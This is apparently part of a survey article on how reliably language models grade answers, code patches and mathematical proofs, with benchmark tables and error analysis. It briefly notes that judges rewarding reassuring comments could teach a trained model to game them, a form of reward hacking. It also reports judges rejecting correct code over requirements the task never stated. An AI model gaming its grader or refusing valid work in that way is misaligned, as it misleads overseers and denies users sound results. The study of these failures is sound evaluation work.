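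The likely explanation is that more thinking can expose a slip in a chain of steps but can't supply a fact the model never learned. To answer the jaw question, for example, a model has to know that the muscle on the left pulls the left side of the jaw forward, which swings the jaw to the right. A judge that has this backwards will carry the mistake through to its verdict however long it reasons. The explanation fits the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model and which beat DeepSeek-R1 by 3 points on knowledge but lost to it by 16 on reasoning. It can't hold for every item, though, because the knowledge category includes physics and chemistry questions that may need calculation.

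Newer judges show a similar pattern on factual accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had models including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 classify answers as accurate or not. They were right 96.5% of the time at the default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. On items the study classes as ambiguous, they were right 64.2% and 64.5% of the time, respectively.

The high overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of items. Judging by the error counts, the ambiguous items make up only about 8% of the total but account for about 80% of the mistakes. The same judges would be much less accurate on a set with more ambiguous items.

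The judges also differed in the kind of mistake they made. About 87% of GLM-5.3's mistakes were false acceptances, while Haiku 4.5's were split almost evenly between false acceptances and false rejections (54% false acceptances at default effort). Across judges, the most detailed prompt cut the share of false acceptances among mistakes from 81% to 52%, but it mostly replaced them with false rejections, and overall accuracy slipped from 96.6% to 96.0%.

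### Where judges stand in 2026

Norman and colleagues reran the JudgeBench pairs in March and April 2026. Scores were 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 92.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, ten points higher than in the original study.

GPT-4o's score rose by ten points in the re-run, but the scoring was more lenient, so the rise does not mean that its judgments improved by that much. The original required the right answer in both orders, while the re-run took one verdict per pair and left ties out of the accuracy figure. When a judge picks a different answer after the order is swapped, exactly one of its two verdicts is right, so a single verdict earns credit on about half of those pairs. If GPT-4o contradicted itself in this way on 20% of the pairs, that alone would raise its score from 56.6% to 66.6%. The average rate of self-contradiction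 in the re-run was 17%, so this explanation is plausible, although the prompts also differed.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how the newer judges would score under the original rule. Subtracting half of each judge's flip rate leaves about 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, and about 76% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 would fall below the 80.9% that o3-mini reached a year earlier. This is less surprising given that Norman and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, while o3-mini was reasoning at high effort.

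Ties make the order of the top two uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher accuracy, but Opus 4.6 has the higher kappa, possibly because only the kappa includes ties. If so, the kappas imply that Gemini called a tie on about 5% of the pairs and Opus on about 2%. Counting those ties as wrong would put Opus ahead, with an accuracy of about 94% to Gemini's 92%.

Norman and colleagues don't split their results by category, so it isn't clear whether knowledge is still the weakest category. It can't be nearly as weak as it was, because even if all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong choices were on knowledge questions, the model would have chosen the wrong answer on only about 8% of them.

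JudgeBench has little room left to separate the best judges. Its pairs come from questions that were difficult for GPT-4o in 2024, and a much stronger model can answer them itself. A score of 96% is therefore weak evidence of how the same judge would do on questions that are difficult for it.

### Judges that grade their own answers

Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on the pairs written by GPT-4o but 44.8% on the pairs made from its own answers. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so changing the writer reversed the two judges' ranking.

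The second set contains proportionally more knowledge questions, but this accounts for little of the 19.5-point fall in Claude's score. If Claude had kept its original accuracy in each category, the new mix would have lowered its score by only about half a point.

The most obvious explanation is selection. The procedure keeps only questions that the writer sometimes gets wrong, and some of these will be easy for any other judge. The writer may also judge its own wrong answers correct, because it still has the misconception that produced them.

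GPT-4o's original 56.6% therefore understates how well it would have judged another model's answers of similar difficulty. On questions where a model's own attempts disagree, a developer who has the model check its work or choose the best attempt should expect accuracy closer to Claude's 44.8% than to its 64.3%.

### Is judging easier than solving?

Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions, then compared their scores with the same models' scores as judges. Judging ought to be easier than solving, since the judge has the right answer in front of it. Each cell shows the solving score, then the judging score.

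| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

The published table swaps Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics. The 67.86% listed for reasoning is 38 out of 56, the size of the mathematics set, and no whole number out of the 98 in the reasoning set gives that percentage. When the scores are switched back, Llama's advantage as a judge of mathematics shrinks to a single pair.

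Overall, each model judges about as well as it solves, except for Gemini, which judges better. The overall scores are close partly because the models score higher at solving than at judging on the coding pairs, which offsets the opposite result in mathematics. In mathematics, all four models did better as judges, by 2 to 27 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot. A judge that fails to solve a problem itself can also check the step where two solutions differ.

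However, a guess on a ten-option question is right 10% of the time, while a judge that guesses consistently can score 50%. Gemini solved 21 of the 56 mathematics questions and judged 36 of the pairs correctly, so it must have judged at least 15 pairs correctly among the 35 questions it failed to solve. A judge with a consistent but irrelevant preference could do as well by luck.

### Grading a question the judge cannot answer

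Settling the matter requires data on individual questions. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) hired finance professionals to write 160 questions with full solutions, each of which took about an hour. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, failing any that contained a mistake. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

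Five of the six models then served as judges. People had already graded the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from the ones it had failed. They also varied the reference solution shown to the judge alongside the answers. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between the judges and the human graders for pairwise judging.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
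|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, every judge was much worse at grading questions it had answered incorrectly itself. GPT-4o and Llama still did better than chance on those questions, so a judge can sometimes grade what it can't solve, but not well enough to rely on. Even this modest success may be partly due to the test's design, because the two answers in each pair came from different models, and Krumdick and colleagues note that large differences in quality can make the choice fairly easy.

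In single-answer judging, GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was only 0.16 on the questions it had failed, and Llama's was 0.13.

A judge's verdicts are worse on questions it fails mostly because it lacks the right answer, rather than because those questions are harder in general. Expert references raised GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had failed from 0.30 to 0.83, with the same questions and the same answers to judge. With an expert's reference, even the small Qwen model could outperform GPT-4o working without one.

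These judges are old, and a newer model will fail fewer of the 200 questions. The weak rows still matter when people use a judge on problems at the limit of its ability, which includes most attempts to evaluate a model as strong as the judge. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages, with and without a reference.

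### What a wrong reference does

A judge can also write its own reference, as the JudgeBench prompt requires. This helped on questions the judge had answered correctly and usually hurt slightly on questions it had answered incorrectly, where it was comparing answers with its own mistake. Judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, especially when they used their own reference or had none.

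The reference doesn't have to come from a person, as long as it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had a kappa of 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked, and the margins of error overlap. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a solution to an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a reference edited to contain a mistake.

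A flawed answer key can therefore be worse than none, and flawed keys are common enough to worry about. Krumdick and colleagues found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the MT-Bench questions, and rewrote those before running the experiment.

Some judges noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a failure. They took factual questions with short answers and replaced the correct reference with a different one, for example by swapping a goalkeeper's name for that of someone who never played football. The judge had to say whether an answer matched the reference it was given, and half of the answers did. These are results on SciQ, a set of science questions.

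| Judge | Accuracy with the correct reference | Accuracy with a random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |

The first column shows that grading a short factual answer against a correct key is easy. In the second column, a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference would score close to zero. Llama's 36% means it sometimes accepted the true answer even though the reference contradicted it.

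The problem almost vanished when the replacement matched something the judge already believed, so the judges could follow the instructions. The problem was also smaller for facts that change quickly, perhaps because judges hold weaker beliefs about them. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference narrowed its gap on SciQ from 49 points to 34, while asking it to reason step by step widened the gap to 66. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points on any of the four question sets, which doesn't support the conclusion by Lee, Hwang and colleagues that the weakness is fundamental and affects every judge they tested.

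The two studies define a correct verdict differently. If the key is wrong and a judge fails a true answer for not matching it, Lee, Hwang and colleagues would count the verdict as correct, while Krumdick and colleagues would count it as an error. GPT-4o's tendency to override the reference gave some protection against a bad key. A judge that follows references as closely as GPT-5 will probably reproduce the key's mistakes, so checking the key matters more with a better judge.

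## Code checked by running tests

Two correct programs for the same problem can look nothing alike, so an answer key is of little use for code. Researchers run the program on test cases, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. The program counts as good if it passes every test and bad otherwise. The judge usually has to predict this result by reading the program, without running it.

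Suppose the task is to count the divisors of a number. A program might find pairs of divisors, such as 4 and 90 for 360, and add two to its count for each pair. It gives the correct answer of 24 for 360, but it gives 10 instead of 9 for 36 because it counts 6 twice. If no test uses a square number, the program passes and is wrongly labelled correct. Tests can also be too specific. If the task is to list the divisors in any order but the test expects them from smallest to largest, a correct program that lists them from largest to smallest fails.

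Both problems are common. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites results for three older repair tools, in which only 51.5% to 62.5% of the patches (changes to existing code) that passed the tests were correct. Human review doesn't reliably remove tests that are too specific. According to SWE-bench, annotators checked the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said many of the tests it had audited in that set rejected correct solutions.

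These errors affect the judges' scores too. A judge that notices a bug the tests don't cover loses a point for being right.

### Solving and judging contest problems

JudgeBench includes 42 pairs of programs for contest problems. Most models in 2024 were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but Tan and colleagues found that in coding most were better at solving problems than at judging solutions.

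| Model | Problems solved (%) | Pairs judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37 of the 42 problems but judged only 27 pairs correctly. The scoring exaggerates this gap, because a judge has to choose correctly with the pair shown in both orders, while a solver needs only one program that passes. Gemini's 26% is about what random guessing would score under that rule.

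The gap probably also arises because a judge's own solution is more useful in mathematics than in coding. A judge that has solved a mathematics problem can compare its final number with the two candidates' numbers. But a judge that has written a correct program may still not know whether a program with a different design is correct, and a single wrong character can make a program fail.

Reasoning models closed the gap within months. DeepSeek-R1 judged 92.9% of the pairs correctly, and o3-mini rose from 83.3% at low effort to 100% at high effort. The perfect score is not conclusive, because a judge with a true accuracy of 93% would get all 42 pairs right about one time in twenty. The pairs also contain only mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024.

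Four of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50% on coding, which is chance level for such models. One of those four, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, scored 76.8% on mathematics.

### Writing code, repairing it and writing tests

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, built a much larger and harder set from 1,055 contest problems. Its 5,352 pairs cover three tasks:

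- **Writing code (2,103 pairs).** The judge sees a problem and two programs, and picks the correct one.
- **Repairing code (2,409 pairs).** The judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and picks the repair that works.
- **Writing unit tests (840 pairs).** The judge sees a problem and two test cases with different inputs, and picks the one whose expected output is right.

Newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the answers, so the mistakes are harder to spot. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on the JudgeBench coding pairs but scored 82% on the new ones. Jiang and colleagues show each pair in both orders and average the two results, so chance is 50% even for a judge that picks a different answer in each order. The table gives accuracy in percent for ten of the 26 judges.

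| Judge | Reasoning model | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 66.3 | 70.9 | 65.7 |
| RM-R1-32B | Yes | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 |
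| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 |

Most judges are least reliable on test cases and most reliable on repairs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because repairs come with more context, such as the error message, while a test case comes with only the problem statement. To check a test case, the judge has to work out the correct output for a particular input without running a program.

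The closest comparison of models with and without reasoning is between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Both are 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family, but DeepSeek trained the second on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The second scores about 8 points higher at judging written and repaired code and 15 points higher at judging tests. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, also outscored the 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught judge by 14 points on written code, though by only 2 on tests.

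Training a model specifically as a judge didn't help on these tasks. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 67.7% over the three tasks, but RM-R1-32B, the judge trained from it, averaged 62.6%. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same series improved from 64.7% to 73.9% after Nvidia trained it to solve mathematics and coding problems. Jiang and colleagues think the data for training judges contains too little code.

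Some pairs of responses mislead most judges. Jiang and colleagues class a pair as hard when few of the strongest judges get it right, so low scores on hard pairs partly result from how the pairs were sorted. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably too weak to take part in the sorting, scored only 43.9% on the hard pairs for writing code, below the 50% expected from guessing. If different judges make the same mistakes, a vote among them won't correct those mistakes.

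### Who wrote the code and how it looks

Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program in 90.5% of the pairs of programs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 69.9% of the pairs it wrote itself. Eleven of the twelve judges in this comparison did better on Claude's pairs, so self-judging is not the main reason for the gap. The mistakes in Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs were probably subtler. A judge's accuracy on an older model's code may therefore overstate its accuracy on a newer model's.

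The gap grows when a judge has to choose among several attempts. Jiang and colleagues collected five programs per problem and gave credit only if the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 42.5% when judging its own.

Swapping the order of the two programs changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second program on all three tasks, while Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct program came first in code-writing tasks and second in repair tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

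Scoring programs separately avoids the order problem but produces many ties. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-14B gave both programs in a pair the same score 47% of the time. It scored the correct one higher in 45.5% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7.6%. If ties counted as half correct, its accuracy would be 69%, close to the 72% it reached in pairwise judging.

Removing comments from the code lowered the twelve judges' average accuracy by only one percentage point, from 70.3% to 69.3%. Misleading comments are a bigger problem. All the models were sensitive to changes in variable names and comments in the version of the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues presented at the 2026 ACL conference.

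Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, studied such changes in five programming languages. Longer variable names, comments declaring the code correct and comments citing an authority made judges more likely to pass the code. A comment describing a different task made them more likely to fail it. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by up to 26.7 points, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. These biases matter most when a judge supplies the reward in training, because a model could learn to write reassuring comments instead of better code.

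### Patches that already pass a test

Contest problems are short and self-contained, but much professional programming involves changing a large existing project. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identified 42 studies of language-model judges in software engineering up to August 2025. Of these, 27 covered generated code and only five covered patches to existing code.

Shi and colleagues studied patches for 48 bugs at Google. They kept 115 patches that made the failing test pass, so the test could not separate valid patches from invalid ones. Three engineers labelled each patch using a rubric that listed the cause of the bug and the requirements for a valid fix, and they discussed any disagreements. They accepted 44 patches and rejected 71.

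The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the same rubrics. It accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches (a recall of 0.93) but also 22 of the 71 invalid ones (a false acceptance rate of 31%), so 22 of its 25 errors were wrong acceptances. An engineer who discarded every patch it rejected would lose only three valid patches, but just over a third of the remaining 63 would be invalid.

The rubric had a large effect on the errors. A model drafted each rubric from the bug report and the developer's fix, and engineers then revised it. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

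| What the judge received | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rubric | 3 | 22 | 0.57 |
| Draft rubric | 15 | 19 | 0.38 |
| Developer's fix, no rubric | 7 | 29 | 0.39 |

The drafts often required a fix much like the developer's, and the engineers removed those requirements. Nearly all the benefit came from the judge rejecting fewer valid patches. The number of invalid patches it accepted rose from 19 to 22, although Shi and colleagues say that the revisions also stopped it from accepting some.

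People also find these patches hard to label. When three raters wrote their own criteria for a separate set of 52 patches, their agreement was only 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Three new raters who shared rubrics reached 0.66. In the main study, the engineers initially disagreed on 34 of the 115 patches, which included 14 of the judge's 22 wrong acceptances. On the other 81 patches, the judge's kappa was 0.75. Only two of the 34 disagreements were about whether the code worked. More often, a rater had overlooked a requirement or the raters disagreed about unnecessary changes.

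The judge's leniency also inflates its overall acceptance rate. It accepted 285 of 504 patches that had passed their tests, or 57%. If its error rates on these patches were the same as on the 115 labelled patches, the correction from the first section gives a true share of about 41%.

A judge can be more accurate when asked a narrower question. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) had agents repair crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked a judge whether each patch had the same structure and logic as the developer's fix. On 79 patches that people had compared by hand, Gemini 3 Flash was right about 71, wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected five. But the judge assessed only similarity, and a different patch can still be valid. The best agent stopped 74% of the crashes and matched the developer's fix for 20%, so its true success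 rate is between the two. Some patches stopped the crash by just skipping the faulty code.

Better labels take a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that grades code with rubrics and took 40 hours of effort per task to build. Cognition reports that the benchmark's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

### When judges reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found mostly the opposite error. They took more than 700 small programming tasks from three collections, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. Five models read one solution at a time and judged whether it met the requirement. Some prompts also asked for an explanation, or for both an explanation and a corrected program. Each cell shows the false rejection rate followed by the false acceptance rate, in percent, on HumanEval, one of the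 three collections.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |

On MBPP, a larger collection, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9% with the longest prompt. That prompt asks for the verdict first, so the explanation that follows cannot improve it. It also asks for an explanation and a fix only if the answer is no, which may encourage the model to find something wrong.

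In nearly half of the 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections, the judge claimed an error in the program's logic, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it added a requirement that the task didn't contain. A few of these rejections may be reasonable, because a short task description can have several plausible readings and the reference solution follows only one.

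The prompt is the best-supported explanation for the difference between these judges and Google's, since each study changed the prompt while keeping the model and the code the same. The revised rubrics given to Gemini 2.5 Pro specified which alternative fixes to accept, while Jin and Chen's judges had only the task description. The bad code also differed. Google's invalid patches had already passed a test, which removed the easiest ones to catch, while Jin and Chen's buggy programs contained known faults. The model may also matter, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not, but neither study tests this separately.

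### Feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested judges on feedback that models wrote about 366 faulty Python programs by school students. They report that the judges accepted over 96% of the comments experts had labelled valid but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Because the judges assessed comments about code, and the labels came from experts rather than tests, the study gives little evidence about whether a judge can predict a test result.

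Plain accuracy is not very informative because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted every comment would be right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is about 69%, compared with 50% for a judge that accepts everything.

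GPT-4o was one of the 14 judges, so it must have accepted at least 83.8% of the valid comments. But it rejected most correct MBPP programs when Jin and Chen asked it to explain its judgments. A judge's leniency on one coding task therefore doesn't reliably predict its leniency on another.

Combining judges helped a little. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, and requiring only four votes to reject a comment caught 30.9%. Jain and colleagues did better at estimating each model's overall share of valid comments, using a correction for the judges' error rates like the one in the first section. This correction can rank models fairly, though it can't identify which comments are wrong. Its largest error in the estimated share was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge.

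### When a judge can run the code

Jin and Chen also tested a filter that checks rejections by running code. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests from GPT-4o. If the original passes and the fix either changes nothing or breaks something, the filter overturns the rejection. Across the five models, the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptances rose slightly for most models, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

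These gains are probably larger than a developer would see in practice. The filter uses the collections' own tests, which the correct solutions should pass, and a developer with tests that good could run them instead of using a judge. A fairer evaluation would use only tests that the judge wrote.

Judges can still be misled if they write tests but don't run them. Moon and colleagues told judges to write test cases before scoring, and misleading names and comments in the code still affected the verdicts. A judge that only predicts a program's output can make the same mistake in the test as in its reading of the program.

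Running code can also be slow, and it reveals only what the test measures. In the Linux study, each run averaged about 19 minutes and cost around $0.28. Agents that could run the patched kernel stopped 75% of crashes, up from 58%, but the share of patches that matched the developers' fixes stayed at about 15%. Many of the additional patches that stopped a crash may have hidden it without repairing its cause, and a judge that only repeated the crash test would accept them all. Every Google patch had likewise already passed its test, so rerunning it would not have caught any of the 22 invalid patches that the judge accepted.

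## Mathematical proofs graded by experts

Many mathematics problems ask for a proof, which has no final answer to compare with an answer key, and two correct proofs of the same claim can have little in common. For example, there are at least two ways to prove that a positive whole number n has an odd number of divisors exactly when it is a perfect square. One proof pairs each divisor d with n/d. The two differ unless d is the square root of n, so a divisor is left over exactly when n is a square. Another proof adds one to each exponent in the prime factorisation of n and multiplies the results, which gives the number of divisors. That product is odd exactly when every exponent is even, which means that n is a square.

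A third attempt might show that squares have an odd number of divisors and stop there. Every sentence in it would be true, but it would prove only half of the claim. A grader has to notice the missing half and decide how much credit the proven half deserves.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a valid argument. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) checked both the final answers and the reasoning in models' solutions to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had found similar numbers of correct answers.

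People, too, find the reasoning harder to grade than the end result. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), several mathematicians graded the same answers to 43 research-level questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic, a yes-or-no question on which guessing would produce about 50% agreement. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked proofs for 11 graduate problems in graph theory. Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 between pairs of experts, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between an expert and GPT-4o.

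### University proofs in QEDBench

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses in ten fields. Five models attempted each problem, producing about 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

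The possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof needs at least 0.9 to pass. A proof that leaves a minor fact unexplained gets 0.9 and passes, while a proof with one small, isolated mistake gets 0.75 and fails.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
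| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the others using the pass-rate formula in the first section. Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the best aligned with the experts' pass rate, but its errors partly offset each other. It passes two in five flawed proofs and fails one in eight valid ones. The researchers consider GPT-5.2 Pro the strongest judge overall, though it still passes 38% of the flawed proofs.

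Some of those wrong passes probably come from small scoring errors. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by 0.13 on average, and a judge that gives 0.9 to a proof the experts scored at 0.75 wrongly passes it, though the score is off by only 0.15.

The grading procedure may also have made the weaker judges less accurate. Each judge had to give a score before justifying it, so a model without built-in reasoning could not work through the proof first. That could explain part of Llama 4 Maverick's leniency, but not GPT-5.2 Pro's, because GPT-5.2 Pro reasons before it answers.

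Gonzalez and colleagues also checked whether judges give proofs higher scores just for looking professional. Scores from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max rose with the density of LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.17, too weak to account for much of the leniency. The judges showed negligible favouritism towards models from their own family.

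### Too generous in combinatorics, too harsh in complex analysis

Whether the models graded too high or too low depended on the field. In combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging finite objects, the average score Llama 4 Maverick gave was 0.36 above the experts' average, and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers, Grok 4's average was 0.15 below the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 below.

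Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments that look rigorous, while in complex analysis they mark proofs down for skipping routine steps that experts accept. Both explanations are plausible, but the proofs also differed in quality between the two fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 9.1%, while the best models were close to perfect in complex analysis.

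That difference alone could reverse the direction of the error, because a judge's mistakes raise low pass rates and lower high ones. A judge with DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates would report a true pass rate of 30% as 54%, and a true pass rate of 95% as 85%. Separate false acceptance and false rejection rates for each field would show how much of the pattern is real.

### A stricter rubric that changed little

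GPT-5.2 Pro drafted two rubrics for each problem, and experts then revised them. One required correct reasoning but allowed solvers to skip steps that any specialist would know. The other was modelled on the marking of a taught course and penalised solvers for using advanced theorems without deriving them.

GPT-5.2 Pro then graded the proofs with each rubric. Its scores had a Pearson correlation with the experts' scores of 0.69 under the first rubric and 0.67 under the second. (A correlation of 1 means that one set of scores rises in a straight line with the other.) Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judge relies on its own standard of rigour and that improving the prompt has diminishing returns.

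The test gives only limited support for that conclusion. The experts graded with the first rubric only, so a judge that followed the second one perfectly might have agreed with them less. The rubrics can also be very similar. The two published for one algorithms problem require nearly the same argument, step by step. Both versions were detailed and specific to the problem, so the test doesn't measure how much a judge gains from having a rubric. For the patches at Google, revising the rubrics did improve the judge's agreement with people.

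### Measuring agreement on a scale

Olympiad graders give each solution 0 to 7 points. Ordinary kappa would treat a 6 in place of a 7 as no better than a 0 in place of a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa avoids this by squaring the gap between the two grades:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from comparing every grade by one rater with every grade by the other. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 7, 5, 2 and 0, and a judge gives them 7, 6, 4 and 1. The squared gaps are 0, 1, 4 and 1, which average 1.5. The average squared gap over all 16 pairings of an expert grade with a judge grade is 13.5, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 1.5/13.5, or 0.89.

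A more lenient judge might give the same proofs 7, 7, 6 and 5. It would rank them almost as the expert does, with a Pearson correlation of 0.95, but its weighted kappa would be only 0.27 because it gives 5 points to a worthless proof. A judge's scores can therefore correlate highly with an expert's even when the judge is much more lenient.

### Olympiad solutions with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions, picked a target grade at random and planted errors that would lower the score to that grade under the marking scheme. Most of the errors were gaps in the logic or misapplied theorems. Two annotators graded the resulting 48 solutions.

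The judges received either both a reference solution and the marking scheme or neither. The table gives weighted kappa and the average error in points, where a plus sign means the judge graded too high. Each grade is the rounded average of 16 attempts.

| Judge | Kappa with both | Error with both | Kappa with neither | Error with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
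| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | +1.83 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

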